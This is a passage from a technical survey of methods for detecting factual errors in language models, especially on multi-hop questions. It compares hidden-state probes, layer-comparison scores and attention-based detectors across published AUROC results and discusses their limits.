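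This only works if the network carries several candidates forward, and Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, found signs that it does. For example, they asked Llama-2-13B for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. Its middle layers raised the scores of several colours at once, and the scores of the matching letters followed a similar order in the output.

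They repeated the analysis on 6,547 questions about celebrities' countries of birth, such as what the country's calling code is. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, a linear map from the scores of 117 candidate countries explained on average more than half of the variation in the final answer scores.

The map still explained over 30% of the variation for invented people, who have no correct country of birth. The second lookup thus seems to work much the same way whether or not the first returns a true result. This fits the idea that the last step can be sound even when the step before it is false.

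These are correlations between raw scores, so they don't prove that the candidate countries cause the answer or that the model adds up probabilities as in the formula. Liu and colleagues also note that models may not split a question into hops at all, and may instead encode the combined relation directly. If one wrong candidate dominates the middle layers, a single-pass answer can be just as confident as a written one.

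### Right answers from wrong bridge entities

Now suppose the question asks for the country where the singer of "Superstition" was born. Wonder and Jackson were both born in the United States, so the two paths lead to the same answer:

P(United States | q) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9

In a single pass, the model gives the right answer with high confidence, even though it has low confidence about who the singer is. With written reasoning, the model may falsely state that Jackson sang the song and still be marked correct. If a detector then detects the false statement and gives the answer a high risk score, this lowers the detector's AUROC, because the label covers only the final answer.

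Models often recover from false statements. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 reasoning texts per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked their facts by web search. The table shows how often the final answer was right on two sets of questions.

| Dataset | All checked facts true | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
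| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of the gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared texts for the same question, false facts were still associated with lower accuracy, but the difference was smaller. Most of the questions needed only one fact, and a false statement in the reasoning may not have been a step towards the answer. The figures therefore don't show how often a wrong bridge entity leads to a right answer.

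### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask whether hidden states and attention would reveal errors better than the probabilities discussed so far. They conclude that hidden states and attention mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. If so, an error that comes from a learned association should look much like a correct answer.

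One of their examples is a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association would give the right answer to a question about where Obama worked. By contrast, a model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may name Portland as her birthplace just because the sentence needs a city.

To separate the two kinds of error, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They ran each prompt normally, then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the normal probabilities P and the blocked ones Q:

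JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. JS is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets differ more. The threshold was the average JS for correct answers. Errors with a JS above it were classed as *associated*, meaning they relied heavily on the name, and the rest as *unassociated*.

| Group | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
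|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The first three in the table are probes on internal signals. The last two each use a single number. One of these, subject popularity, is measured by Wikipedia page views and is not an internal signal.

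| Detector (AUROC) | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

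On LLaMA, the scores were 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated ones. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed scored 0.62 and 0.84, respectively. Probes on the last hidden state still did better than chance on associated errors, so that state contains a weak signal of correctness.

The attention result partly follows from the method, because the team used attention to the name to define the groups. So they also disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the last token. This strongly changed the output for correct answers and associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

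The team also trained LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong and keep answering those it got right. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. But it refused questions that led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

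All the prompts in the study asked for a single fact. Extending its findings to bridge entities is an inference, and it involves two separate steps:

- The wrong bridge entity may itself be an associated error. A model may choose Jackson because it links him strongly with American soul hits, in which case the first hop would look like ordinary recall.
- The second hop may be a correct recall about the wrong person. If the model has written "Michael Jackson", finding his mother is close to one of the study's own prompts, and its internal signals should resemble those of a correct answer.

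The inference about the second hop is weaker for single-pass answers, where the bridge entity is not in the text and several candidates may be active at once. A detector may also still work on the chain as a whole, because hidden states at the final answer can carry information from the earlier text, including any uncertainty or conflict at the first hop.

### Confident answers from false passages

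When the model is given passages, the false premise can come from them. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested this on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. They asked each question with no passage, with an accurate passage, and with a version of the passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to contain plausible false information. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every question 15 times in each condition.

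The researchers selected questions that a model got mostly right with no passage and mostly wrong with the misleading one. Uncertainty was generally lower and varied less with the misleading passage than it had for the correct answers, even though a cautious model should become less certain when a passage contradicts what it has learned. The shift was largest in Gemma3-12B and modest in Fanar1-9B.

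They measured uncertainty from the model's K highest token scores before softmax, a₁ to a_K:

uncertainty = K / Σ (a_k + 1)

Higher scores therefore count as stronger evidence. When asked who was president of the United States, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden", with a score of 30.6 for the first token. When given a passage that said "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered with that name, with a first-token score of 45.3. This measure isn't equivalent to the confidence in the worked example above, because adding the same amount to every score would lower the measure without changing any token probability.

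The study shows that a false premise can produce a confident wrong answer even when the model had the knowledge to answer correctly. It doesn't isolate the bridge entity, since the rewriting could change any part of the supporting text. Accurate passages also lowered uncertainty, so some of the effect may come from having any passage to rely on. Zhou and colleagues evaluated their hidden-state probes on other datasets, so it is unknown whether a probe would catch these errors.

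There is weaker evidence that one true fact can also make a model overconfident about the rest of a chain. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (2026) added correct intermediate facts to 160 three-hop questions from the MuSiQue benchmark and measured how strongly confident wording was linked to answers that a stronger retrieval system could improve. The score, where 0.5 means no link, rose from 0.613 with no added facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.536 with all three. Lathkar kept the same labels after adding the facts, so the scores don't measure whether the new answers were wrong. On HotpotQA bridge questions, Lathkar found no significant link between confidence and the need for better retrieval.

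### Why a multi-hop dataset may still score well

Many multi-hop errors have a simpler cause: the model doesn't know one of the facts. Each hop adds another person, place or thing that may be obscure. Cheang and colleagues found that errors about obscure people were mostly the kind that detectors handle well. The table divides LLaMA's answers by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

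| Subject's page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Unassociated errors made up 99% of all errors in the lowest group and 71% in the highest. A detector could therefore find errors more easily in a multi-hop dataset full of obscure subjects than in a single-fact dataset about famous people.

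The size of this effect follows from the definition of AUROC. If a detector faces two kinds of error and one set of correct answers, its overall AUROC is the average of its scores on the two kinds, weighted by their shares. Using the last-token scores for LLaMA as an illustration, with the shares from the highest and lowest groups:

famous subjects: 0.71 × 0.93 + 0.29 × 0.69 = 0.86

obscure subjects: 0.99 × 0.93 + 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.93

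Suppose the obscure questions are multi-hop and some of the errors are wrong bridge entities that the detector can't distinguish from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the detector scores 0.93 on the rest, the multi-hop dataset would score below the famous single-fact one only if the bridge errors made up more than about 16% of all errors. Real scores would differ, partly because the 0.93 and 0.69 come from separate probes. When the team trained one probe on both kinds of error, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell to about 0.8.

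This counter-argument is also weak because a model that doesn't know the answer doesn't always show uncertainty. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, treat knowledge and certainty as separate properties of an error, because a model can state a false answer with certainty whether or not it knows the right one. They found confident mistakes on single-fact questions too, so these mistakes don't require a chain of facts.

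A chain can thus make an individual error harder to detect without lowering the score for a whole dataset. For the same reason, a difference in scores between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which contains mostly single-fact trivia questions, could come from the mix of errors rather than the number of hops.

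## Detecting errors from hidden states

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers rather than the single number of a token probability, so it may contain traces of an error that are missing from the probabilities. Orgad and colleagues tested this with linear probes on four models and ten datasets. They trained the same kind of probe on TriviaQA, on closed-book HotpotQA and on HotpotQA with its passages, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

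### How to train a probe

The first step is to collect the model's own answers. For most datasets, each model answered 10,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions in free text, choosing the most probable token at each step. Some studies instead take their wrong answers from another source. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.98 on a version of TriviaQA with synthetic wrong answers. A detector may reach that score partly by learning how synthetic text differs from genuine text, so the score is a poor guide to how well it would detect a model's own mistakes.

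Orgad and colleagues then labeled an answer correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. The exception was Natural Questions with passages, where they had a language model grade the answers instead.

A probe usually takes one hidden state per answer, so researchers have to choose which token it comes from. Earlier probes mostly used the last token of the question or of the whole answer. Orgad and colleagues proposed using the *exact answer tokens*, which are the tokens that would change the answer's correctness if altered. For example, if a model answers the question about the Diamond Head Classic with "Buddy Hield was the MVP, and he plays for the Sacramento Kings, a team based in California," the exact answer tokens are those of "Sacramento Kings".

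To find them, a program searches the text for the reference answer. If the reference answer is missing, Mistral-7B-Instruct gets up to five attempts to extract the short answer the model gave. The team drops any question where every attempt fails, so that failed extractions cannot indicate which answers are wrong.

"Buddy Hield" is not an exact answer token, because only the team's name affects the label. If the model names the wrong player, a probe at the team's name can detect the mistake only if attention has moved some information about it to that position.

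To choose which layer to probe, Orgad and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data for validation, trained a probe at every layer and kept the one with the best validation score, which usually came from a middle or later layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a peak near layer 14 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Orgad and colleagues used the output of the feed-forward block rather than the full hidden state, but their preliminary tests found no significant difference between the two.

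Fitting the probe is ordinary logistic regression. With p = σ(w · h + b) as the estimated probability that an answer is correct and z as its label, training searches for the w and b that minimise:

loss = −Σ [ z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over all training answers and grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with about 4,000 weights could fit chance patterns in the roughly 8,000 training answers. A more flexible classifier adds little. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable*, a small neural network's AUROC was within 0.01 of the linear probe's in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

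Finally, the probe scores the answers to the test questions, which were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer. Orgad and colleagues repeated the process with different random splits and resampled test sets. On the question-answering datasets, the scores usually varied by less than 0.01.

### TriviaQA and HotpotQA compared

The four models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The datasets also covered film roles, arithmetic, sentiment and pronoun resolution. In nearly all the datasets, the probes' AUROC was high just after the question, fell as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again, less strongly, near the end.

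How well errors can be detected may depend heavily on which token's hidden state is used. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on closed-book HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.72 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the last exact answer token. For the base version of the same model, it was 0.78 and 0.80. Using the last generated token could therefore make errors on a dataset look much harder to detect than they are, especially with models that keep writing after they have answered.

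The table gives the AUROC at the last exact answer token.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Closed-book HotpotQA is not clearly harder than TriviaQA. The score on HotpotQA is 0.04 lower for Mistral-7B, 0.01 lower for Llama-3-8B, and the same for both instruction-tuned models. Only the Mistral-7B gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

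Supplying the passages lowers AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. The number of hops stays the same, so it can't explain this drop. A fairer test of the effect of hops when passages are supplied is to compare HotpotQA with Natural Questions, whose search queries mostly ask for one fact. On Natural Questions, the probes scored 0.81 and 0.86 for the two Mistral models and 0.75 and 0.78 for the two Llama models. Their scores on HotpotQA were 0.07 and 0.11 lower for the Mistral models and almost the same for the Llama models.

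These results date from 2024 and come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 combine facts far more reliably, and their remaining errors may show up differently in their hidden states.

### Token probabilities and self-evaluation

A probe needs thousands of labelled answers, so it should beat methods that need none. One simple baseline is the lowest token probability within the exact answer. Another is self-evaluation, in which the model receives the question and its own answer and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the confidence score. The table shows the AUROC of both baselines in the same experiments.

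| Model | Lowest probability: TriviaQA | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, with passages | Self-evaluation: TriviaQA | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

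Orgad and colleagues' claim that their probe "consistently outperforms all other baselines" holds for the two instruction-tuned models and three datasets in their main results. For both base models, the lowest token probability did as well as the probe on TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, the probe led in all four models, by 0.02 to 0.09 in the closed-book setting and by 0.07 to 0.10 with passages. These leads were larger than on TriviaQA for every model except Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the probe's largest lead was 0.11 on TriviaQA.

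Whether multi-hop questions look harder depends on the detector. From TriviaQA to closed-book HotpotQA, the probe's score fell by at most 0.04. The score for the lowest token probability fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in three models and rose by 0.02 in the fourth. Self-evaluation fell by 0.02 to 0.18 and was hardly better than guessing on HotpotQA. This is what one would expect if some errors on questions that need a chain of facts show up in the hidden states but not in the output. But TriviaQA and HotpotQA also differ in topic and question wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the second hop.

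Self-evaluation also does badly in the more recent *Grounding Probes* (2026), where an observer model processes a set of passages and an answer that another model wrote from them. Linear probes on the hidden states of four observers reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of such answers. When the researchers asked the same observers whether any part of the answer lacked support, the probability of "Yes" gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. They used a single template for the question, so better wording might narrow the gap.

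### How much of the signal is question difficulty?

The hidden state at the end of the question can't reflect the answer, so a probe on that state detects only whether the model is likely to get the question wrong. The probe still does well in the closed-book setting.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, closed-book | HotpotQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
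| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

For Mistral-7B-Instruct on closed-book HotpotQA, using the question alone gives a score of 0.80, and adding the answer raises it to 0.85. Much of what the best probe detects may therefore be question difficulty.

AUROC rewards this because it mostly compares answers to different questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 10% wrong answers, and half are hard, with 70% wrong answers. A detector that knows only which half a question belongs to gives every hard question the same high risk score and every easy one the same low score. Of the wrong answers, 87.5% belong to hard questions, and 75% of the right answers belong to easy ones. With ties counted as half, the detector's score is:

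AUROC = 0.875 × 0.75 + ½ (0.875 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.75) = 0.81

It reaches 0.81 without using the answers at all.

Such a detector can still help decide which answers a person should check, but it can't choose between "Sacramento Kings" and "Chicago Bulls" as answers to the same question, since both would get the same score. Orgad and colleagues tested whether their probe at the exact answer could make that kind of choice by sampling 30 answers to each question and selecting the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy on TriviaQA, on the arithmetic problems and on a pronoun-resolution task. In some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. The exact answer tokens must therefore carry some information about the answer itself. The team didn't repeat the experiment on HotpotQA, so it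 is unknown how much this information contributes on multi-hop questions.

The question-only scores also suggest why passages make detection harder. In the closed-book setting, a question about an obscure person already signals a likely error, because the model probably never learned the facts. Once the passages supply those facts, obscurity should matter much less, and the question-only probe's score drops to between 0.53 and 0.63. Including the answer then adds 0.12 to 0.24, compared with 0.05 to 0.10 without passages. If this explanation is right, the overall score falls because an easy cue disappears, and the traces of error in the answer may be as clear as before.

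Some errors remain hard to recognise in either case. Orgad and colleagues used the 30 samples per question to sort the TriviaQA questions by how the model's answers varied, then trained new probes to predict the category. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These stable errors resemble the association-driven ones that Cheang's team found hard to separate from correct recall.

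### Why newer comparisons don't settle the matter

Few recent studies report AUROC for single-fact and multi-hop datasets side by side. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts and grading. In its results for Qwen3-8B, whether multi-hop errors appear harder to find depends on the detector, even among those that use the model's internal states. PRISM scored 0.877 on the single-fact dataset TriviaQA and 0.656 on the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA, while ICR Probe scored 0.630 on TriviaQA and 0.656 on HotpotQA.

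There are two reasons to discount these figures. First, *OpenHalDet* treats HotpotQA as a task of extracting answers from evidence, whereas its TriviaQA questions are open-ended, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more hops from the effect of being given passages. Second, the HotpotQA test seems to be tiny. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, that a detector ranks correctly. All the HotpotQA scores are multiples of 1/128, which would happen if there were only 128 pairs, for instance from 8 wrong answers and 16 right ones. With so few pairs, a handful of answers could reverse the ranking.

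Large differences also occur between single-fact datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested detectors that use fewer than ten neurons of Gemma 3 4B. They scored 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on an open-domain version of Natural Questions. This spread of 0.35 is far wider than any gap the 2024 probes showed between TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Because single-fact datasets differ this much from each other, comparing one of them with one multi-hop dataset can't show the effect of an extra hop.

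### Comparing layers with one another

An ordinary probe depends on the exact values in one hidden state and often works poorly on tasks it was not trained for. Some newer detectors instead use the relation between layers. These are interesting for multi-hop questions because, in Biran et al.'s experiments, a model sometimes resolved the bridge entity too late for the second lookup. Such a late change might appear as disagreement between layers.

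Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, measure the disagreement between every pair of layers at the chosen token. They first use softmax to turn each layer's vector into shares, and then compute the KL divergence between layers i and j:

p(i) = softmax[ h(i, t) / T ]

S(i, j) = KL( p(i), p(j) )

T is a constant that controls how evenly softmax spreads the shares. The softmax runs over the entries of the hidden state, not the vocabulary, so these shares are not the model's next-token probabilities. S(i, j) usually differs from S(j, i), so a 32-layer model yields a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, about a quarter as many as one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier made of many small decision trees then predicts from the map whether the answer is correct.

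On datasets it was trained on, the method did slightly worse than an ordinary probe at ranking errors, by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points on average, but its estimated probabilities were closer to the actual outcomes.

Badash and colleagues tested closed-book HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and reported area under the precision–recall curve rather than AUROC. For Qwen3-14B, the scores were 0.81 on HotpotQA and 0.59 on TriviaQA, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct they were 0.75 and 0.46. On this metric, the score for guessing equals the share of answers that are wrong, so the higher HotpotQA scores do not show that multi-hop errors are easier to detect. For example, if a model got 75% of HotpotQA and 35% of TriviaQA wrong, guessing would score 0.75 and 0.35.

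The paper also reports that its method beats LOS-Net, a detector based on output probabilities, by 14 points on HotpotQA. However, its table lists the same two scores for LOS-Net regardless of which of three datasets it was trained on. Real results would almost certainly vary, so this comparison is best set aside.

A related method needs no labelled answers in its basic form. Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, track how quickly a token's hidden state approaches its final value. At each layer l, they compute its similarity to the state at the last layer, L:

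s(l) = h(l, t) · h(L, t) / ( ‖h(l, t)‖ ‖h(L, t)‖ )

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers then locate the layer k where the curve of s bends most sharply, ignoring the first few layers. Two scores describe the curve before and after the bend:

stability = 1 − variance of s(1), …, s(k)

convergence = [ s(L) − s(k) ] / (L − k)

A token's confidence score is the average of the two. To score a whole answer, the method adds up the token scores, weighted by the attention weights of one head in the last layer. It uses the head that spreads its attention most evenly.

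The convergence score is based on the idea that a confident model settles early and then moves steadily to its final state, but the formula doesn't quite express this. Because s(L) is always 1, convergence equals [1 − s(k)] / (L − k). The score is therefore high when the state at the bend is still far from its final value and few layers remain, so a high score can reflect a late, steep change as well as a decisive one. On multi-hop questions, a late change might be a sign of an error.

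The results are good but hard to explain. On Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy, which samples answers and groups them by meaning. With Qwen-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a text, the combined score reached 0.77, although stability alone scored 0.51 and convergence alone 0.47, both close to guessing. Two such scores can combine into a good one if their noise cancels out, but Bu and colleagues don't show that this happens. They did not test a multi-hop question-answering dataset, so the link to late bridge entities remains a conjecture.

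### Separating the answer from the question

If much of a probe's signal is question difficulty, one remedy is to remove the question from the answer's hidden state. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, do this with a projection. Let h(Q) be the hidden state at the end of the question and h(A) the one at the end of the answer, both from the same layer. The part of h(A) that does not point along h(Q) is:

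v = h(A) − [ h(A) · h(Q) / ‖h(Q)‖² ] h(Q)

For example, if h(Q) = (2, 0) and h(A) = (3, 4), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from h(A) leaves v = (0, 4), which is at right angles to h(Q).

The method then selects layers and individual entries of v where right and wrong answers differ most. It scores each candidate by the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread within the groups. It also avoids picking several layers that carry nearly the same information. A small neural network makes the final prediction from v alone or from v and selected entries of h(Q).

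On TriviaQA, v alone scored between 0.82 and 0.87 across four models. Adding the question back as a separate input raised this to between 0.90 and 0.92. SAPLMA, an earlier detector that applies a small neural network to the answer's hidden states, scored 0.83 to 0.87. The improvement from adding the question supports the view that successful detectors partly measure difficulty.

A further experiment supports the same view. Yao and colleagues trained detectors on general questions and tested them on biomedical ones. With Qwen3-14B, a detector that used only the question scored 0.71, one that used only the answer scored 0.66, and one that used the projected vector v scored 0.77.

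The projection removes only some of the information about the question. It deletes one direction out of thousands, and by the end of the answer, attention has already mixed information from the question into many others. None of the study's four datasets is multi-hop, so it is unclear how v would behave when the model answers the second half of a question correctly but about the wrong person.

### Errors in answers from passages

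When the passages contain the facts, a model can go wrong by ignoring the text or by misreading it, and a detector can look for signs of each. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from an ideal model whose next-token probabilities P* reflect everything it should know. They compare these with the actual model's probabilities P:

−Σ P*(y) ln P(y) = H(P*) + KL(P*, P)

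The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The first term on the right, the entropy of P*, covers cases where several continuations are equally good, such as two phrasings of one answer. The second term measures what the actual model lacks and is the one that should predict errors.

Nobody knows P*, so the researchers approximate it by imagining the same model with the best possible prompt. The two versions then share all their weights and differ only in their hidden states, h* and h. This gives an upper limit on the second term:

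KL(P*, P) ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

W is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores. The limit still contains h*, which is unknown, so Bakman and colleagues write the difference between the states as a sum of gaps along many directions, each representing a feature of the model's behaviour. They assume that three features matter most when a model answers from passages: relying on the passages, understanding them and being honest.

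They find each direction by running the model on contrasting inputs. For reliance, they tell the model in one prompt to look at the context and in another to use its own knowledge. For comprehension, they give it the passages once unchanged and once with the correct answer appended. For honesty, they tell it in one prompt to be honest and in another to be a liar. In each case, they subtract one hidden state from the other for many questions and take the main direction of the differences.

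The final score is a weighted sum:

score = c₁ (h₁ · v₁) + c₂ (h₂ · v₂) + c₃ (h₃ · v₃)

Each v is a feature direction, and each h is the average hidden state of the answer at the layer chosen for that feature. The method learns the three weights from 256 answers labelled right or wrong, so in practice the detector is a probe with three inputs. The derivation motivates the choice of inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the score tracks the gap to an ideal model.

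The study tested the method on HotpotQA with passages. The table compares its AUROC with those of SAPLMA, trained on the same number of labels, and two methods that need no labels. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature gaps | 0.780 | 0.714 | 0.761 |
| SAPLMA | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
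| Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.651 |
| Perplexity | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.586 |

Feature gaps clearly beat SAPLMA with one model, tied with another and lost slightly with the third. Both supervised methods did better than the two that used no labels. The supervised scores are close to the 0.74 to 0.77 that Orgad and colleagues obtained with passages. The models and graders differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the newer design mainly reduces the number of labels needed. It used 256, compared with 10,000 for the 2024 probes.

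Bakman and colleagues also tested feature gaps on questions about scientific papers and long stories. With Llama and Qwen, feature gaps scored higher on HotpotQA than on either of these. With Mistral, they scored 0.714 on HotpotQA, 0.759 on the papers and 0.651 on the stories. Errors were not consistently harder to detect when the model had to combine two paragraphs than when it had to search a long document.

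## Detecting errors from attention patterns

Information moves between tokens in a transformer only through attention, so connecting a chain of facts depends on it. In the "Superstition" example, attention has to carry the singer's identity to the last word of the prompt. If the prompt includes passages, attention also has to bring the relevant sentences to the answer. A failure in one of these transfers might show up as unusually weak attention weights.

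Some errors occur without weak transfer, including those from learned associations, which Cheang's team found hard to detect from attention. A model that firmly associates "Superstition" with Michael Jackson may attend to the song title as strongly as one that correctly names Stevie Wonder.

### Attention to the constraints in a question

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. For example, a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the publication date. The check V(k) equals 1 if the answer satisfies constraint k and 0 if not. The answer is a factual error if any V(k) is 0.

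Their detector, SAT Probe, measures how much the last token before the answer attends to the words of each constraint. If a constraint has several tokens, the method uses the largest weight. Collecting this weight from every head in every layer gives a list A(k), which has 1,024 numbers for Llama-2 7B. A linear probe turns the list into a probability that the answer meets the constraint, and the method multiplies these probabilities if there is more than one constraint:

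p(k) = σ(w · A(k) + b)

p(correct) = p(1) × p(2) × …

If the probe gives the author a probability of 0.9 and the period 0.7, the answer gets 0.63.

The team tested Llama-2 models of three sizes and found that attention to the constraints was generally weaker when the answer was wrong. Three of the ten datasets had two constraints per question. Their questions were about books by a given author from a given period, Nobel laureates born in a given city, and words with given first and last letters. The table compares SAT Probe with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own answer) and with a probe that used both.

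| Model | Dataset | Attention | Confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Books | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7B | Nobel laureates | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 7B | Words | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 13B | Books | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 13B | Nobel laureates | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 13B | Words | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 70B | Books | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 70B | Nobel laureates | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 70B | Words | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

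Attention had a higher AUROC than the answer's probability in six of the nine comparisons. Combining the two signals matched or beat the better single signal in eight of the nine, so attention weights seem to contain some information that the answer's probability lacks.

SAT Probe's average AUROC across the three models was 0.81 on the seven datasets with one constraint and 0.72 on the datasets with two. Confidence's average AUROC fell by about as much, from 0.80 to 0.70. The second constraint may not have caused these drops, because the datasets also differ in subject, and one of them tests spelling.

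SAT Probe can also estimate which constraint an answer violates, whereas confidence is a single number for the whole answer. On the word questions, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.93 for the first-letter constraint but 0.61 to 0.75 for the last-letter constraint. On the book questions, its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.87 for the author and 0.70 to 0.82 for the period.

Among the attention methods in this section, SAT Probe comes closest to locating a failed hop, but the two constraints in the book example do not form a chain. Both apply directly to the book, and the model can check the period without knowing the author. In the "Superstition" question, the second fact is about Stevie Wonder. SAT Probe requires the constraint tokens to be identified in advance, and Wonder has none because his name is not in the prompt. A probe could instead track attention to the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", where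 Biran's team often found the bridge entity, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues studied only constraints on the answer itself.

Part of the signal reflects question difficulty, as it did for hidden states. Attention weights alone predicted how well known a basketball player was, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and the models were more accurate about famous players. But popularity doesn't explain the whole signal. When Llama-2 7B gave players' birth years, SAT Probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for popularity alone.

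### The lookback ratio

When the prompt supplies the facts, a model can go wrong by relying on its own text instead of the passages. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure this with the *lookback ratio*. For each head, they average the attention weights on the N context tokens and, separately, on the m tokens generated so far:

context = (1/N) × sum of a(t, j) over the context tokens j

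new = (1/m) × sum of a(t, j) over the generated tokens j

lookback ratio = context / (context + new)

*LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring models through attention, specifies that t is the position just before the token in question, because the model produces the token there. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and gives the averages to a linear probe.

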